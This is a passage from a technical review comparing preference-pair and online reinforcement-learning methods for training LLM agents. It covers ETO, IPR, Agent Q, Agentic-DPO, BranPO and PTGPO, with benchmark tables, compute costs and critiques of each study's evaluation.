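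On ALFWorld with the 1.5B model, collecting ETO's pairs took about 30,000 model calls and 67 minutes. Collecting IPR's step-level pairs took 25 times as many calls and more than five times as long, but in a single round they produced no measurable improvement over ETO.

The extra training time looks more reasonable in the 2024 paper, but the comparison there is too favourable to IPR. Xiong and colleagues report that training on WebShop took 5.3 hours for IPR and 2.5 for ETO, and they weigh the extra time against a gain of nearly 6%. The 5.3 hours cover three rounds, but the gain comes from the fourth. After three rounds IPR led ETO by 0.8 points, and a fourth would probably have brought the total to about seven hours.

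HPL itself beat both baselines. With the 7B model, its best version led IPR by 9.5 points in ALFWorld's familiar rooms and 6.0 in unseen ones, but by only 1.0 to 1.5 on the WebShop and InterCodeSQL scores. ALFWorld allows 30 turns per attempt and the other two allow ten, which fits the idea that finer comparisons matter more in long tasks. HPL also trains on everything IPR does plus the group pairs, so the better method again had more data.

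### Agent Q on short and long tasks

Putta and colleagues found a similar contrast between short and long tasks. On WebShop, where an attempt averaged 6.8 steps, Agent Q scored 0.9 points higher than the agent trained on trajectory pairs. That is about ten of the 1,087 test tasks, and less than half the standard error expected for a test of that size. The baseline score is uncertain by more than this gain, because the caption of the results chart gives 37.5% and the text gives 40.6%. Putta and colleagues attribute the small gain to the short tasks, in which the model can learn from the final result alone which steps were good.

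OpenTable bookings took 13.9 steps on average. The agents there improved in stages:

| Training of Llama-3-70B | Success on OpenTable |
|---|---|
| None | 18.6% |
| SFT on 600 of its own successful attempts | 67.2% |
| Then DPO on whole trajectories | 71.8% |
| Or DPO on step-level pairs, labelled by search results alone | 75.2% |
| Or DPO on step-level pairs, labelled by search results and the critic | 81.7% |

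About three-quarters of the paper's headline rise from 18.6% to 81.7% came from SFT. Step-level pairs without the critic added 3.4 points over trajectory pairs. Even with 500 test bookings, the standard error of such a comparison would be nearly three points. The search also explores many alternatives for each task, so some of the gain may come from broader exploration.

The critic's 6.5-point gain is more convincing, but it is stronger evidence for getting a second opinion on each step than for branching.

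Another problem is that GPT-4V both supplied the training rewards and decided whether the test bookings had succeeded. Putta and colleagues chose it because it agreed with human verdicts better than a text-only model did. But if it sometimes accepts a booking with the wrong details, the agent can learn to make such bookings, and the test will count them as successes. People could measure how often this happens by checking a sample of the final bookings.

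For an agent that can undo its actions, searching during use helped more than any of the preference training. On WebShop, search raised the original model from 28.6% to 48.4%, and the trained Agent Q model with search reached 50.5%. On OpenTable, search raised the SFT model to 84.3%, which is higher than Agent Q without search, and raised Agent Q to 95.4%.

### Agentic-DPO against SFT, ETO and GRPO

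Agentic-DPO has the clearest lead over trajectory pairs. With the 2B and 4B models on τ-bench, it beat ETO by 6.7 and 5.9 points, each more than four times the standard error. The 20.5-point lead with the 9B model is less informative because ETO's three runs differed so widely that at least one must have gone badly wrong.

Chen and Yuille also compared it with GRPO, which samples several complete attempts at a task and reinforces those that score above the group's average. These are the success rates on τ-bench, with the time per training step for the 9B model where they measured it:

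| Training | 2B | 4B | 9B | Time per step, relative to SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 18.0 ± 2.0 | 20.4 ± 2.1 | 21.7 ± 2.2 | 1 |
| SFT with the extra formats | 22.1 ± 3.1 | 26.5 ± 3.2 | 23.8 ± 4.2 | – |
| DFT, a reweighted form of SFT | 25.4 ± 2.8 | 29.8 ± 2.1 | 33.0 ± 3.0 | – |
| GRPO | 32.1 ± 1.9 | 35.4 ± 1.8 | 40.0 ± 2.5 | 13.6 |
| Agentic-DPO | 35.2 ± 1.6 | 38.5 ± 1.4 | 41.4 ± 3.5 | 1.6 |

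With the largest model, the difference between Agentic-DPO and GRPO is well within what chance could produce, and Chen and Yuille describe the two as matching. Matching GRPO at about an eighth of the time per step would be a very good result, but the ratio doesn't account for how many steps each method took. Chen and Yuille also attribute the 1.6 figure to the two passes over the expert's and the student's action, so it may not include the time spent sampling the student's mistakes.

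GRPO may also have been at a disadvantage because Chen and Yuille used groups of only four attempts. A group provides no training signal if all its attempts succeed or all fail. At a success rate of 20%, about 59% of groups of four would have mixed results, compared with 83% of groups of eight.

#### Does the test reward copying the expert?

Two of Chen and Yuille's three benchmarks probably reward an agent for taking the expert's route, which is what Agentic-DPO trains it to do. Chen and Yuille say their single-turn evaluation requires an exact match, which appears to describe StableToolBench. Mind2Web, a set of recorded web tasks, compares each action with the one in the recording, so an agent that finds another good route gets no credit.

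The 9B model's scores fit this concern. On StableToolBench, SFT with the extra formats scored 92.2% and GRPO scored 88.6%. On τ-bench, which checks whether the agent completed the task, GRPO scored 40.0% and SFT scored 23.8%. Agentic-DPO's lead over ETO on Mind2Web (64.4% to 56.8%) therefore deserves less weight than its results on τ-bench. However, exact matching can't explain Agentic-DPO's lead over SFT, because SFT also copies the expert.

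#### Do the training and test tasks overlap?

For τ-bench, Chen and Yuille trained on "released retail trajectories" and tested on the original released retail tasks. They do not say whether the trajectories come from those same tasks. If they do, the model may have seen the correct customer lookups and order changes during training. The SFT model would have seen them too, and it scored only about 20%, so overlap alone would not produce a high score. But overlap would favour whichever method fits the expert's steps most closely. Chen and Yuille also report exactly 3,786 training pairs for both τ-bench and StableToolBench, which is probably a mistake because the two sets come from different sources.

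One of their experiments avoids the problem. They trained the 9B model on ToolACE, a public collection of tool calls, and tested it on BFCL-v3, a separate function-calling benchmark:

| Training | Standard tasks | Tasks from real users |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82.7% | 56.1% |
| SFT | 81.9% | 51.5% |
| Agentic-DPO | 84.2% | 57.2% |

Agentic-DPO avoided the damage SFT caused, but it improved on the untrained model by only one or two points. Gains as large as those on τ-bench may therefore require training data close to the test tasks.

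#### Did the baselines get as many updates?

Chen and Yuille gave all methods the same model, expert trajectories and test procedure, but they do not say that they equalised the number of updates. In their experiment on refresh rounds, round zero is SFT with the extra formats, and every later round adds more training. If the SFT baseline stopped at round zero, Agentic-DPO trained for longer. The extra training matters because SFT supplies most of Agentic-DPO's early gradient.

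DFT uses no rejected steps and changes only how SFT weights its loss, yet it achieved 43% to 57% of Agentic-DPO's improvement over SFT on τ-bench. The rest may come from the preference pairs, longer training or the choice of states. Continuing SFT on the same states for the same number of updates would show how much the pairs contribute.

### Online reinforcement learning with branches

In 2024, online reinforcement learning looked like a poor alternative to training on stored pairs. When Xiong and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B with PPO, an older online algorithm, its average score fell from 60.6 after SFT to 42.0. A version of PPO that rewarded every step reached 64.8, still below ETO. Xiong and colleagues chose stored pairs partly because online training was unstable.

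Online training has since become much more reliable, and several methods now use branches in it. The current model generates a batch of branches, and the program uses their rewards to update the model before it generates the next batch. The pairs therefore have little time to go out of date.

#### BranPO

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *BranPO*, start from complete attempts and branch near the end. The method, first published in February 2026, works as follows for agents that answer questions by searching:

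1. The model makes several complete attempts at a question.
2. The program cuts each attempt before its last step and samples one or two new continuations. On harder questions it also tries cutting one or two steps earlier.
3. It stops when a continuation changes the outcome from failure to success or the reverse, and discards continuations that do not.
4. The shared prefix receives the average reward of its continuations, and the program compares this average with those of the other attempts. Each continuation is then compared, by its own reward, with all the other continuations for that question.

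Suppose the model makes two attempts at the sneaker task, with a reward of 1 for an exact match and 0 otherwise. Attempt A finds the right pair but buys it in black. Attempt B searches for "black and blue sneakers" and buys the canvas pair. Both fail, so the model learns nothing from them under GRPO. BranPO goes back to the product page in attempt A and generates a new continuation that clicks "black and blue" and succeeds, but no continuation of attempt B succeeds.

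A's prefix now has an average reward of 0.5 and B's has 0. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives them weights of +1 and −1. The successful continuation gets +1.41 and the two failed ones get −0.71 each. The update therefore reinforces both A's search and the choice of the right colour. A stored pair that branched at the product page would train only the colour choice, because the shared prefix cancels out of the DPO loss.

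Zhao and colleagues argue that averaging gives an unbiased and less noisy estimate of the prefix's value. Their proof assumes that the program keeps every continuation, but BranPO keeps only those that change the outcome, which biases the estimates towards 0.5. For example, if a prefix leads to success 10% of the time and the program samples up to two new continuations from one cut, the estimate averages 0.14, which is a small error.

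Branching late works well for search questions. When Zhao and colleagues cut attempts just before the final answer and sampled 32 continuations, the share of questions with at least one right answer rose by 10% to 25% over a single try. Branching late may work less well for computer use, where Hu and colleagues found that errors surfaced a median of 17 steps after their cause, because BranPO normally goes back at most three steps. For ALFWorld, though, Zhao and colleagues divide each attempt into four segments and go back one segment at a time.

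They also ran Tree-GRPO, the tree-search method of Ji and colleagues that branches from randomly chosen steps. The table gives F1 scores, which measure how well the words of an answer match the reference, averaged over four sets of questions:

| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-4B | Seconds per training step, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 52.8 | 57.2 | 439 |
| Tree-GRPO | 52.5 | 53.4 | 424 |
| BranPO | 55.6 | 59.8 | 429 |

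Branching at random did not help on these questions, and with the smaller model it did worse than using whole attempts. On a training set with easier questions, Tree-GRPO reached 48.1 and BranPO 53.2. BranPO takes longer than GRPO to produce attempts (191 seconds per step against 108), but it trains on fewer of them, which saves slightly more than the extra time. These times cover only the first five training steps, and later times depend on how long the agent's attempts become.

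The table doesn't show how much the scores vary by chance, and another result suggests that the variation could be large. Zhao and colleagues prove that BranPO without branches is identical to GRPO, yet in their tests the version without branches scored 48.5 and GRPO scored 50.7. The version without branches may have had fewer attempts per question, which could explain the gap. If both had the same number, chance can move these averages by about two points, and BranPO's lead over GRPO in the table is less than three.

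#### PTGPO

Restoring the environment takes time, and *PTGPO* (Chen, Li and colleagues, October 2026) avoids it by matching states across ordinary attempts. The model attempts each task eight times. Where several attempts pass through the same state, the program arranges the actions that followed into a tree and computes the average reward at each node. An action's credit is the average reward at the node after it minus the average at the node before it.

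Suppose four attempts reach the same results page in the shopping task:

| Attempt | Product opened | Colour chosen | Reward | Credit for the product | Credit for the colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and C | 75-dollar pair | "black and blue" | 1 | +0.17 | +0.33 |
| B | 75-dollar pair | "black" | 0 | +0.17 | −0.67 |
| D | canvas pair | "black and blue" | 0 | −0.50 | – |

The average reward is 0.5 on the results page and 0.67 after opening the 75-dollar pair, so opening it gets +0.17, even in attempt B. GiGPO, an earlier method that also matches states, would compare B's final reward with the page's average and score the same click −0.50. Attempt D gets no credit for its colour because only one attempt went that way, and the program needs at least two to continue the tree.

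PTGPO then scales these credits, sums the credits each action receives from different starting states, and adds the ordinary GRPO signal for the whole attempt. Averages over two attempts are noisy, but requiring more attempts per node lowered the success rate. With a minimum of eight, success on ALFWorld fell from 92.6% to 84.3% because the trees became too shallow.

Because the matching ignores what each attempt did earlier, it has the same weakness as matching pages in logs.

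#### Stored pairs and online training compared

Gao and colleagues and Chen and colleagues used the same starting model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and so did Zhao and colleagues on ALFWorld. Where there are two ALFWorld figures, they are for familiar and unseen rooms:

| Training | Data | ALFWorld success | WebShop full success |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETO | stored trajectory pairs | 72.6%, 77.9% | 33.2% |
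| IPR | stored trajectory and step-level pairs | 73.1%, 78.1% | 33.7% |
| HPL | the same, plus groups of steps | 82.6%, 84.1% | 35.2% |
| GRPO | online, whole attempts | 77.6% | 66.1% |
| BranPO | online, new branches | 93.6% | – |
| PTGPO | online, matched states | 96.0% | 82.0% |

The online tests allowed more turns (50 instead of 30 on ALFWorld and 15 instead of 10 on WebShop), so the scores are not strictly comparable. But when Chen and colleagues prompted the untrained model to reason before acting, it fully succeeded on 19.5% of WebShop tasks, the same rate as in the other paper. The extra turns are therefore unlikely to explain the difference of over 40 points between HPL and PTGPO.

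Much of that difference does not come from branching, since GRPO doesn't branch and its success rate on WebShop was nearly twice that of every method using stored pairs. On ALFWorld, GRPO was about level with IPR, and finer credit for individual steps accounted for most of the difference. The PTGPO and GRPO scores there, with spreads of 1.1 and 5.2 points over three runs, are too far apart to be explained by chance.

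None of these experiments used the same branches both as stored pairs and in online updates. The closest to a direct comparison is on τ-bench, where Agentic-DPO, which trains on stored pairs, performed about as well as GRPO, which trains online.

Labelling pairs with rollouts takes a lot of compute, which is also the usual objection to online training. PTGPO runs 160 iterations of 128 attempts each, for a total of 20,480 attempts, or at most about a million model calls on ALFWorld. One round of IPR's step-level pairs took 750,000 calls. With the 1.5B model, a PTGPO iteration took about 213 seconds late in training, and at that rate the whole run would take nine or ten hours on eight GPUs. Collecting IPR's step-level pairs and training on them took between six and seven hours, on different hardware. Building the trees accounts for less than 1% of PTGPO's time.

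Agentic-DPO is much less demanding than either, because it never runs the environment. Online training needs an environment that can handle thousands of attempts while the model trains, and an automatic reward for each attempt. A company with recordings of a booking site but no test copy has neither, but it can still sample the student's next step and pair it with the recorded one. A developer can also inspect the stored pairs before training and reuse them for another model, although the rejected steps will then be the first model's mistakes.
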